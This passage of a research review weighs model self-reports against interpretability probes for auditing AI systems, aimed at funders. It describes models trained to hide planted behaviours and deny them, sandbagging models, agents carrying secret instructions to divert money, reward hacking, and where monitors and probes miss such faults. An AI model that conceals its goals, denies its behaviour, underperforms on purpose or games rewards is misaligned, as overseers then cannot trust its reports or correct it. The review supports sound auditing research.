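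Naming the concept depended on largely different components from detecting it. The researchers began the model's reply with a yes, so it only had to name the concept. It named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time, and still did so 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. This is direct evidence from inside a model for Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification.

Training strongly affects whether a model reports what it detects. In the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, detection without false alarms first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemma's training to refuse requests seems to have suppressed its reports. Removing the refusal-associated direction from its activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used to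 train the vector, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues take these results as a sign that reports depend heavily on a threshold set by training. If so, the low success rates in the original experiment may understate how often models detect something, but what they detect remains unclear.

The second study, by Zou and colleagues (September 2026), used the task in which a model names which of ten words received an injection. They swapped the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an injection. In each of three models, a set of 32 gate heads affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two router heads in a later layer affected which position it named. They also combined gate head outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' position 38% to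 40% of the time and the gate heads' position 3% to 5% of the time.

Resetting the gate heads made the models more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still carried the location. The location had reached a late layer but often didn't appear in the answer. This is hard to explain if the injected vector turns directly into words, so it gives some support to Lindsey's fourth criterion, that a model registers its state before reporting it.

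Macar and colleagues found no single attention head or layer that mattered much. The difference may come from the tasks. Zou and colleagues injected at one earlier word, so attention had to carry the information to the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the models aren't just detecting anomalies. When they injected random vectors of the same size, the models reported injections no more often than on untouched prompts. Concepts the models located well produced only slightly larger changes in the activations the gate heads read, but those changes were better aligned with what the heads respond to. When the researchers replaced a word with the concept word instead of injecting anything, the models identified its position at most 11% of the time, which is roughly chance.

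That last test partly answers Singh and colleagues, but swapping one word in a list of ten is a much smaller irregularity than telling a model that it is obsessed. Zou and colleagues also injected concepts only in the first few layers and chose the 300 that the models located best. Some of their false-alarm rates were low, but Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection on an average of 37% of untouched prompts across the ways of labelling positions.

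Detection can depend on what researchers inject even if the report contains nothing about it. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and not to music, but it makes the same noise whatever is burning. The evidence suggests that these models similarly detect meaningful concepts but not every disturbance, and that the name they give a concept comes largely from something other than this detection.

### What a funder needs to know

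Singh and colleagues think that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its activations to judge that a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. On their view, introspection requires a second process that takes a representation of the first as input. The two processes should be separable and fail in different ways. For example, a failure of the first gives a wrong answer, while a failure of the second might give a right answer with the wrong level of confidence.

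They hold that behaviour alone can't establish this, because the same answers could come from one process or two. They don't think the gates in Gemma establish it either, since a gate could respond to ordinary irregularities without representing the model's own state. Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can itself be introspection, provided the anomaly is internal, causes the report and doesn't translate directly into an answer, so part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means.

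Both sides, however, used interpretability to make their case. The critics used classifiers, steering and the logit lens, and the defenders used transcoders and swapped activations. Lindsey's original experiment needed little interpretability, but explaining its results took much more. Macar and colleagues used existing transcoders for Gemma, the kind of large, expensive dictionaries that interpretability researchers now disagree about funding. The two kinds of research were complements here, because introspection research made those dictionaries more useful and the study that used them found ways to make reports more accurate.

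A funder interested in auditing doesn't need the strong claim. Auditors need reports that are accurate, specific and caused by the state in question, whether or not a separate monitoring process produced them. The strong claim would help predict whether accuracy on one kind of report extends to others. If a single process monitored many of a model's states, accurate reports about injected words would be some reason to trust its reports about goals. But researchers can also test directly whether accuracy carries over.

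A report that something is wrong could be useful even if it doesn't identify the fault. If 20 of 1,000 conversations involved a fault, and the model reported a problem in half of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag 59 conversations, 10 of them faulty. An auditor who could look inside the model for only 59 conversations would find about one fault by choosing at random, but 10 by following the reports, assuming inspection always detects a fault when there is one. The reports would make each inspection more valuable, so introspection and interpretability would be complements. If the model could accurately name the fault, the auditor might not need to inspect the model, and the two would start to be substitutes.

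So far, researchers have mostly planted thoughts in models to test whether they can detect that something is odd. A sycophantic model that defers to a doctor's hint may be working as it usually does, with nothing unusual to detect. Detecting oddities might therefore reveal tampering but miss a model's most common faults.

### An experiment that would decide

A better test would vary the text and the activations independently. In some trials, the prompt would push the model towards one concept, such as bread. In others, researchers would inject a vector for a different concept, such as dust. The remaining trials would use both or neither. Researchers would adjust the prompt and the injection until each had a similar effect on the model's ordinary writing, and they would remove the vector before asking any questions. The model would then pick the concepts from a shuffled list and label each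 as coming from the text or from an injection.

If the model only registers that something is odd, it would flag all three kinds of altered trial but do no better than chance at naming the concepts or their sources. If the effects of steering merely linger, the model might pick "dust" but be unable to say where it came from. If its reports track its internal states, it should attribute "bread" to the text and "dust" to the injection, even when both are present.

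A second model should answer the same questions after reading the same text and replies, to check that the answers don't depend on clues any reader could use. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that earlier studies rarely made this comparison. When they included an observer, it usually saw only the input or was the same steered model answering about another model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) comes closer to the rest of the design. It studies models that process both images and text, and varies the image independently of the injected concept, with controls for random vectors and a bias towards "yes".

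To test the strong claim as well, researchers would need to find the components that produce correct reports and disable them. If the model could no longer report dust but still wrote about dust when steered, that would be evidence of a separate process for reporting. A funder could skip that step and pay to repeat the first part with states that arise in ordinary use. For instance, researchers could find cases where a doctor's remark changed a model's diagnosis and similar cases where it made no difference, then test whether the model can tell which is which.

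## Can reports be checked without looking inside the model?

Researchers can check whether a doctor's remark changed a model's diagnosis by rerunning the case without the remark. If checks like this worked for every kind of report, introspection research could get its ground truth without interpretability.

Binder, Plunkett and their colleagues scored self-reports against behaviour, which works only if researchers can elicit that behaviour. If a model flatters one company's staff and treats everyone else normally, a researcher who doesn't know about the habit will probably never see it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the habit into the model themselves, because they then know what an accurate report would contain.

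### Planting a habit and teaching the model to hide it

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models this way, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users even when they are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. All the models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

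The team planted every behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains a model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues count it as a confession when one of these models reveals its behaviour in reply to a prompt unrelated to it. Models trained on transcripts confessed about 9% of the time, and models trained on documents about 51%. The 9% figure is better evidence of introspection because the transcripts only demonstrated the behaviour, whereas the documents described it in words that the models could repeat.

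The team next trained the models not to confess. An automated system extracted confessions, and another model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. The team trained some models only on the rewritten replies and others with KTO, a harsher method that also penalises the original confessions. After KTO, confession rates fell to about 1% for transcript models and 2% for document models. There are 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

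All 56 models still showed their behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did. Training had removed the reports but left the behaviour, and the team established this without examining activations.

Planting a habit doesn't guarantee that it takes hold, however. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed. If a model lacks its documented habit and denies having it, the denial is true, but a researcher who trusts the documentation will mark it as a failure. Researchers therefore need to check a model's behaviour before grading its reports against the documentation.

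Sheshadri and colleagues used the Llama models to compare auditing tools. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the model being audited continued them as plain text, outside its role as an assistant.

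Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten replies, the agent averaged 46.9% with the tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The agent sometimes followed false leads from a tool, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

### One adapter for many models

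If researchers can plant one habit in a model and score its reports about that habit, they can plant hundreds and use them to train models to give better reports. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspection Adapters* using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be added to a model without changing its original weights.

The researchers made nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, here called M, for their main experiments. Each copy has its own adapter, Δᵢ, which gives it a known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another always recommends the cheapest home.

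They then trained a single introspection adapter, A, to work on all the copies. They asked each copy general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and trained A to make it answer with a description of its own behaviour. In symbols, they minimised

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)]

where x is the question and y is the correct description. The behaviour adapters stay fixed during this training. A is the same for every copy, and the questions give away at most the type of behaviour or task, so the model has to get the rest of the description from Δᵢ.

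The team then trained the adapter further to reduce invented reports. They set aside a tenth of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on the corresponding copies and had a judge model score them from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the better one. Some pairs consisted of the true description and a description of an unrelated behaviour.

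The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the finished adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool and 44% for activation oracles, the best interpretability tool. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

Even so, the adapter is the best evidence that introspection research can do without interpretability. Training it required known behaviours, but no probes, concept vectors or feature dictionaries. An auditor must be able to add weights to the suspect model but doesn't need to read its activations. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that training mostly brings out information the model already has. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the model is introspecting in the strict sense.

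The adapter's weakness is false reports. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but on models without a planted behaviour it tends to report behaviours from its own training set. The UK AI Security Institute had made two models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. A version of the adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its replies on these two models, and in 15.8% of its replies on AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model sandbags from 10% to only 19%. The adapter also got the circumstances of the sandbagging wrong, describing passwords and question types like those in its training set.

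An auditor can use a model's behaviour to confirm its report only if the report describes a condition that the auditor can recreate. If a model reports that it praises only Anthropic's researchers, the auditor can submit the same work twice, once with Anthropic's name and once without, and compare the replies. False reports do less harm when they can be tested this way, because they waste only a few minutes. A report of sandbagging is harder to test, because a low score looks the same whether the model can't do better or won't.

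The adapter also had trouble revealing motives. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a Llama version of the model that exploits 52 supposed biases of reward models. Over 100 questions, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 habits, while the model alone revealed two. The adapter never revealed that the habits all served to get a higher score. An auditor could confirm each of the 16 by testing for it and still not know their shared purpose.

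### From planted habits to unplanned ones

Developers mostly worry about habits that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model. Success on planted habits therefore supports the adapter only if it carries over to unplanted ones.

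Training models to report their behaviours carries over well to new behaviours of a familiar kind. When Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one category of behaviour, 20.5% of reports about unseen behaviours from the training categories were correct. With seven categories, 64.4% were correct. On AuditBench, where both the behaviours and the training methods were unfamiliar, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and adding more categories didn't help.

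Memorisation is part of the reason. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter trained on 520 fine-tuned models had practically memorised them after 300 steps. It could then recognise a model and recite its description, which is no use on a new one. Their remedy is to make extra training models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

A model with these averaged weights tends to blend both behaviours, so its correct description combines the two. The method raised the share of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. On the hardest group of models, trained on documents and then with KTO, the gain was only 0.36 points. Averaging also can't create a kind of behaviour that none of the original models had. Boëlle and colleagues say that generalising from ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning remains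 difficult, which is a serious gap because developers rely on reinforcement learning to train current models.

An auditor may also want to know about a habit the model had before anyone built the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. Reports identified the behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when the researchers added it after training the adapter, but only 8% to 10% of the time when it was already in the starting model, and so in every copy the adapter trained on. Without an adapter, the rate for these models was 0%. Most unplanned habits in a released model would be of the harder kind, already present in the starting model.

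Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied behaviour that was closer to unplanned. Their models had learned a narrow behaviour and generalised it in a way the training data didn't show. One was trained only to answer trivia questions wrongly, for example by giving Paris as the capital of Latvia, but in some settings it also gave false answers to direct questions of any kind. None of the introspection adapter's 500 reports on this model described this broader tendency to give false answers.

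The adapter's results on planted habits were also hard to predict. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers was right. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that slips French phrases into English replies, and on none for a model that switches to French entirely. For the second model, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described some other behaviour, so an auditor who saw only the answers would have had no warning that they were wrong.

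They instead train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own training data. They record the model's activations on this data, subtract its activations on ordinary prompts, and train the adapter to keep the resulting direction active while the model describes itself. This succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and cut the share of false reports from 59% to 29%. For the trivia model, a judge counted 420 of 500 reports as describing the general habit. That count is probably too high, because independent raters agreed with only about 30% of such verdicts.

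The direction Kutsyk and Zieliński use is effectively a concept vector. When they replaced it with a random direction, the adapter stopped reporting the behaviour. So a simple interpretability technique made self-reports more accurate, even though the reports could be scored from behaviour alone. Interpretability can complement introspection research without providing its ground truth.

All of these tests used habits that were already known. An unplanned habit can serve as ground truth only after someone has found it by other means, so any test set will favour habits that are easy to find. The odd replies that Karvonen and colleagues collected from ordinary use partly address this, since nobody planted them, but they too had to be visible in a transcript.

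### How exact the training answers must be

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often don't need to keep producing new explanations while a model trains on them. Li, who co-authored the study, had warned that explanations could go out of date during this training.

They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as a hint or a statement about the user's role. The correct explanations came from rerunning the original model. Training minimised

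L = explanation loss + λ · KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The first term rewards the model for reproducing explanations of the original model. The second penalises it for answering ordinary questions differently from the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The model's behaviour changed a little anyway, so in some cases the old explanation was no longer true of it. In those cases, it gave the explanation that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, although nobody had trained it on those explanations. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. As a control, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the changed model, and the copy did this worse than the changed model itself.

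Coupling persisted even after training on another model's explanations. Llama 3.1 8B's explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. A Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's explanations, with its behaviour held close to the original Qwen's, still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's. But its accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% when it trained on Qwen's explanations.

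The effect disappears without the penalty on changed behaviour. The model then drifts further from the original, and its explanations fit the original better than they fit the model itself. Too many wrong answers in the training data also prevent the effect. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues updated the explanations at every step to match the model's current behaviour, then replaced a chosen share with random wrong ones. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. It is unclear how this fits with the success of Llama's explanations, which started at 53% agreement. The researchers also found some evidence against their account when they varied the learning rate, so 70% is a result from one task, not a general rule.

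Coupling also can't develop if the behaviour never varies. A model that refuses every harmful request will refuse with or without a statement about the user's role. The correct explanation is then always "no change", and the model can learn to repeat it without introspecting.

If the result holds more widely, researchers can train self-reports on rough answers and reuse those answers across similar models. That would weaken one argument that the two fields are complements, because a programme that gets its training answers from interpretability would need fewer of them and could tolerate more errors. But Guo and colleagues used only answers from reruns, and nobody has shown the same result for answers about internal states. Errors also matter more in scoring than in training, because a model that described itself perfectly would score only 70% against an answer key that was 70% correct.

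Guo and colleagues looked inside the model to find out why coupling occurs. They swapped activations between prompts and found that swaps which changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty on changed behaviour, the correlation was 0.53. This suggests the model uses some of the same computation to answer and to explain. Guo and colleagues expect self-explanation to remain complementary to probes and similar tools, and don't know whether it would stay accurate in a model that had learned to deceive.

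### Why interpretability needs behaviour too

Interpretability may also depend on behavioral evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model can't by itself show what the model believes, wants or intends. Their main example is belief. Researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones and take its success as evidence that the model has beliefs. But the probe might succeed just as well if the model only accepted the statements without believing them.

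Friedman and Duede use the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell the two apart in a model, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch how it behaves.

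The difference could matter to the auditor in the acid reflux case. Suppose a probe indicates that the model represents acid reflux as the correct diagnosis. The doctor's remark may have convinced the model, or the model may just be going along with the doctor. If the model gives a different diagnosis when someone else asks about the same patient, it was probably just going along with the doctor.

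Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. Observations of fish catching prey showed that those signals resemble communication from other fish, and that signals from prey cover a much smaller area of the body. When the researchers tried these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

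The argument is strongest for states such as beliefs, which people define partly by how they affect behaviour across many situations. It is weaker for narrower claims, such as that a certain attention head carries information about a hint. But researchers rely on behaviour for these claims too, both when they steer a model and when they label examples to train a probe.

Friedman and Duede don't reject interpretability, but they doubt that it matters most. They also recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, which is a problem for any method that relies on behaviour. If they are right, better behavioural tests would make both introspection research and interpretability more valuable, and a funder who considers only those two fields could overlook that such tests are worth funding too.

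### What each kind of report allows

How much an auditor can check without looking inside the model depends on what the report is about. Reports of past behaviour are the easiest to check, because the auditor can read the record. Reports of a tendency take more work, but the auditor can run many cases and count how often the behaviour occurs.

A model's reported reason for a single act is harder to check. Suppose the patient's heartburn and the doctor's remark would each have been enough to make the model diagnose acid reflux. If the auditor removes only one, the diagnosis stays the same, so neither seems to matter. If the auditor removes both, the diagnosis changes, but this doesn't show which one the model relied on, though tracing the computation might.

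Reports about present states are still the sceptics' best case for interpretability. If a model has a suspicion that never affects its behaviour, there is nothing outside the model to check its report against.

| Kind of report | Example | Check from outside | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | It agreed with the doctor earlier in the conversation | Read the record | Little, if the record is complete |
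| Tendencies | It usually defers to doctors | Run many varied cases, and use planted habits to test the method | Habits with rare triggers, and models that behave differently in tests |
| Present states | It suspects that this is a test | Change the situation and see whether the report changes | States that don't affect behaviour, or that arise only when someone asks |
| Reasons for one act | The doctor's remark changed its diagnosis | Rerun the case without the remark | Causes that back each other up, and the steps between cause and answer |

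## Do the two methods miss the same problems?

An auditor who can't confirm a model's report from outside can look inside the model with a probe. The probe helps most with faults that the model failed to report. If it misses those faults too, the auditor finds no more faults with both methods than with the model's report alone.

Suppose questioning misses 30% of faults and probing also misses 30%. If the misses are independent, probing misses 30% of whatever questioning missed, so both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 30%. For cases in between,

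joint misses = 0.09 + 0.21φ

where φ is the correlation between a miss by one method and a miss by the other.

The two methods' misses can be correlated even if the methods have nothing in common, because some faults are hard for both to detect. Suppose half the faults are easy and each method misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each method misses 50%. Each method then misses 30% of all faults. If the misses are independent within each half, 13% of all faults go undetected by both methods, compared with 9% if the misses were independent overall.

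The two methods can be substitutes even if their misses are independent. If each misses 30% of faults independently, probing finds 21 faults in 100 that questioning missed. If questioning improves and misses only 25%, probing adds 17.5. It would still add 21 only if the five newly reported faults were ones that probing missed anyway. So a funder needs to know which faults better introspection would catch, as well as how many.

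### Where each method fails

Some causes of failure affect only one method, and others affect several.

| Cause of failure | Asking the model | Probe | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't use the state when it reports | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| The model hides the state | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| No word fits the state | Misses it | Can catch it, given labelled examples | Misses it |
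| Researchers misread what a direction means | Not affected | Gives a wrong reading | Gives a wrong reading if it learned from their labels |
| Nobody thought to look for the concept | An open question may catch it | Misses it | May catch it |
| A language model invents the description | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Nothing in the model represents the fault | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

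A model may answer "no" when asked about a state because it has no access to the state or because it is hiding it. *Strangers to Themselves* includes a test that helps to separate these explanations. When researchers asked models directly how they would behave, the answers correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04. The models denied being sycophantic almost every time and generally understated their harmful behaviour. The researchers then tried a list experiment, a survey method meant to make embarrassing admissions easier, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. It failed wherever direct questions had failed. This is evidence against simple reluctance as the explanation, though a model trained to deny something might deny it in any format.

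Asking the models how AI assistants in general would behave removed most of the understatement, and the answers correlated with the models' own behaviour at 0.16. The models seem to have had a little information about assistants in general but almost none about themselves, and training them to be more honest wouldn't supply it.

Asking a model and using a trained explainer can both produce invented answers, and this is the failure they most clearly share. They may even invent the same answer, so agreement between them may not be good evidence. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and Llama, both models' most common wrong guess was "apple". Language models learn from similar text and can have the same default answers. A probe returns a number, so it avoids this problem unless a language model writes up the results.

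### Probes and questions on the same cases

Earlier work mostly compared probes with outside monitors, language models that read and judge a transcript. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 paper on conversations where errors could cause serious harm, found that simple probes performed about as well as medium-sized monitors and used far less compute. It did not establish whether any dangerous state can be detected only from activations.

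In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the text alone can't reveal a lie. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model should know is false. In nearly all of these, a careful reader could spot the lie because it contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on eight models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One model, for example, made up citations when asked about AI safety. Each model lied by denying its own goal, but also truthfully denied goals it didn't have.

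The researchers followed each denial with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They supplied the answer "Yes" and then "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. They also calculated a self-report score by comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. This score needs no activations, but it reveals more than the answer alone, since a model can say "Yes" while giving "No" an unusually high probability.

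Both methods were measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 50%. Across the eight models, the median was 90.8% for the best-studied probe and 91.3% for self-report. For these models, an auditor who could see the answer probabilities would have gained little on average by using a probe instead of self-report. But similar medians don't show whether the two methods missed the same lies.

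The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform in maths, with an AUC of 63%. This rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but it caught only 2% of them when the prompt described the user as being on the free tier.

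Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the failed cases the model may not have believed it had the goal, and a lie detector can't catch a false statement that the model believes. Self-reports have the same limit, but a probe trained to detect the fault itself doesn't. For example, Hong and colleagues labelled their examples by rerunning questions without the hint, so their probe could in principle detect a doctor's influence even if the model was unaware of it.

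A test closer to the acid reflux case had more encouraging results. The researchers chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key said something different. When the model changed its answer, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe and self-report both distinguished swayed answers from unswayed ones almost perfectly. In three weaker models, the probe did better. But this hint was blatant, and models may be much worse at recognizing when a doctor's passing remark has swayed them.

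Probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. Every probe scored at least 98% on all but the smallest Qwen model, while self-report scored between 70% and 96% across the Qwen models. On Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, self-report was nearly perfect.

Probes also did better with AI agents that had secret instructions. In one test, a user asks an agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the secret instructions tell it to also send $5,000 to someone else. The researchers set each method to wrongly flag 1% of innocent steps. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the secret task began than self-report did. On a second set of tests, a probe flagged 73% of these steps for the largest Qwen model and 92% for Kimi K3. When the same models read their own transcripts,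 they flagged 42% and 76%.

A 1% false alarm rate per step adds up over a long run. The Qwen runs in that second set averaged about 66 steps, and if false alarms were independent, an honest run of that length would set off at least one about half the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

For detecting factual errors, asking the model may not be necessary. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in its output, measured from its word probabilities, matched or outperformed a probe in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper describes the two signals as partly independent and recommends combining them, but does not test the combination.

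### When the question changes the state

A probe and a self-report can also agree for the wrong reason. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models hold 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with a probe's readings of the same state, taken before the question and as the model began its answer.

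Probe scores taken before the question were little related to the ratings. Over a conversation, the scores for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose. Even in the cases where the two were positively and significantly related, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. For scores taken after the question, the figure was 13.6%. The question had moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

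An auditor who asked the model first and then read its activations might therefore take the agreement as confirmation, although neither method had measured the state the auditor wanted to know about. The ratings also weren't very specific, since only 9 of 32 were related more closely to the probe for their own state than to one of the other probes.

This doesn't show that the probes were right and the ratings wrong. Martorell and Bianchi built the probes by telling models to act, for example, happy or sad, so the probes may measure the tone of a reply rather than a lasting state. But steering with the probes changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases, so the models used some of the information the probes measure when they answered. We would expect low agreement between two methods that fail independently, but also between two useless methods.

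### What models leave unwritten

The interpretability company Goodfire has looked inside models for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. Some models copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Goodfire's description of hacking also covers reasoning about hidden tests, so the rates may include runs that few people would call cheating.

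The researchers made a concept vector from simple invented examples of code with and without hacking. To find out what it meant, they searched ordinary web text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about a mapping program that hid information it would need later. These passages support the label, but they all discuss cheating. If the vector responds to that topic, it might activate when a model merely reads about cheating.

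Goodfire found that its probes caught hacks that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. How useful they would be elsewhere depends heavily on how common hacking is. If a probe catches 90% of hacks and raises false alarms on 5% of honest runs, 95% of its alarms would be correct when half of all runs involve hacking, but fewer than 2% would be correct when one run in 1,000 does.

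The comparison was with monitors that read the models' reasoning, not with asking the models whether they had cheated. The result is good evidence that activations contain information missing from the text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found with Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. It doesn't show that the models would have denied cheating if asked.

A probe adds less when a hack is already visible. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that hacks found in training are often lazy and obvious, so checking the output can catch them. Subtler hacks, where a probe would help most, almost never came up in the experiment, so training had little chance to reinforce them.

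Written reasoning can also continue after a model has settled on its answer. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, probes could sometimes decode the final answer from the activations well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning early shortened it by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

Lindsey explained in December 2026 that such unwritten thinking was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what models are thinking. The team also has to explain real incidents, including attacks by Claude on outside computer systems, and wants to predict how training will affect later models. OpenAI has also reported that a newer model's written reasoning is a less complete guide to what the model does.

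If written reasoning reveals less, probes become more valuable even if introspection improves. Suppose that reading the reasoning finds 80 of 100 faults, asking the model finds 40 and probing finds 30, all independently. Reading and asking together miss 12 faults, and probing finds 3.6 of those on average. If reading finds only 50 faults, reading and asking together miss 30, and probing finds 9 of those. If asking then improves to find 60, probing still finds 6 faults that the other two miss, compared with 3.6 originally.

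In this example, better introspection lowers the value of probing from 9 to 6, so the two are still substitutes. The loss of written reasoning also makes asking more valuable, for the same reason. But asking may tend to fail in the same cases as reading the written reasoning, which favours probing. A model that leaves something out of its reasoning to conceal it has the same motive to leave it out of a self-report. The models that Hao and colleagues tested often failed to report a reason even when it was written in their reasoning, so asking may be a poor way to recover reasons that were never written down.

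### How to count joint misses

A direct test would have two teams audit the same models blind. One team would only question the models, and the other would only read their activations. Some models would have faults that researchers had already confirmed from behaviour, and others would have none. The teams would have equal budgets and work to the same false alarm rate. The researchers would record whether both teams, only one, or neither found each fault.

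The second team would need activations from ordinary conversations, since Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest that almost any added question would disturb the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes rely on a follow-up question, so they would belong in a separate trial. Trained explainers would also belong in a separate trial, since they could otherwise introduce the same fabrications as self-reports.

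The test would have to be large. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one fault. If each team missed 30% of these faults, both would miss about 5 of the same ones if their failures were independent and 17 if they were identical, which is an easy difference to detect. But a correlation of 0.3 would produce about 9 joint misses, which could easily be chance. With 500 faults, the same correlation would produce about 77 joint misses instead of the 45 expected from independent failures, a difference far too large to be chance. AuditBench also has only 14 distinct behaviours, so its 56 models provide less evidence than 56 unrelated faults would.

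Researchers should count the faults that both methods miss, separating those that models hide from those that they seem unaware of. Probes might help a lot with the first kind and little with the second, and a single total would obscure that difference. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a 2025 study of models built to keep secrets, is a starting point for the first kind because it tried both questioning and activation-based methods on the same models. It also notes that outside auditors generally can't see a model's activations before release, so many of them couldn't use even an effective probe.

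## How to divide a budget under each outcome

Until someone runs an audit of that size, funders must divide their money without knowing how far they can trust self-reports. The right division also depends on what others already fund, since an extra researcher usually adds less in a crowded field.

### Where people and money go now

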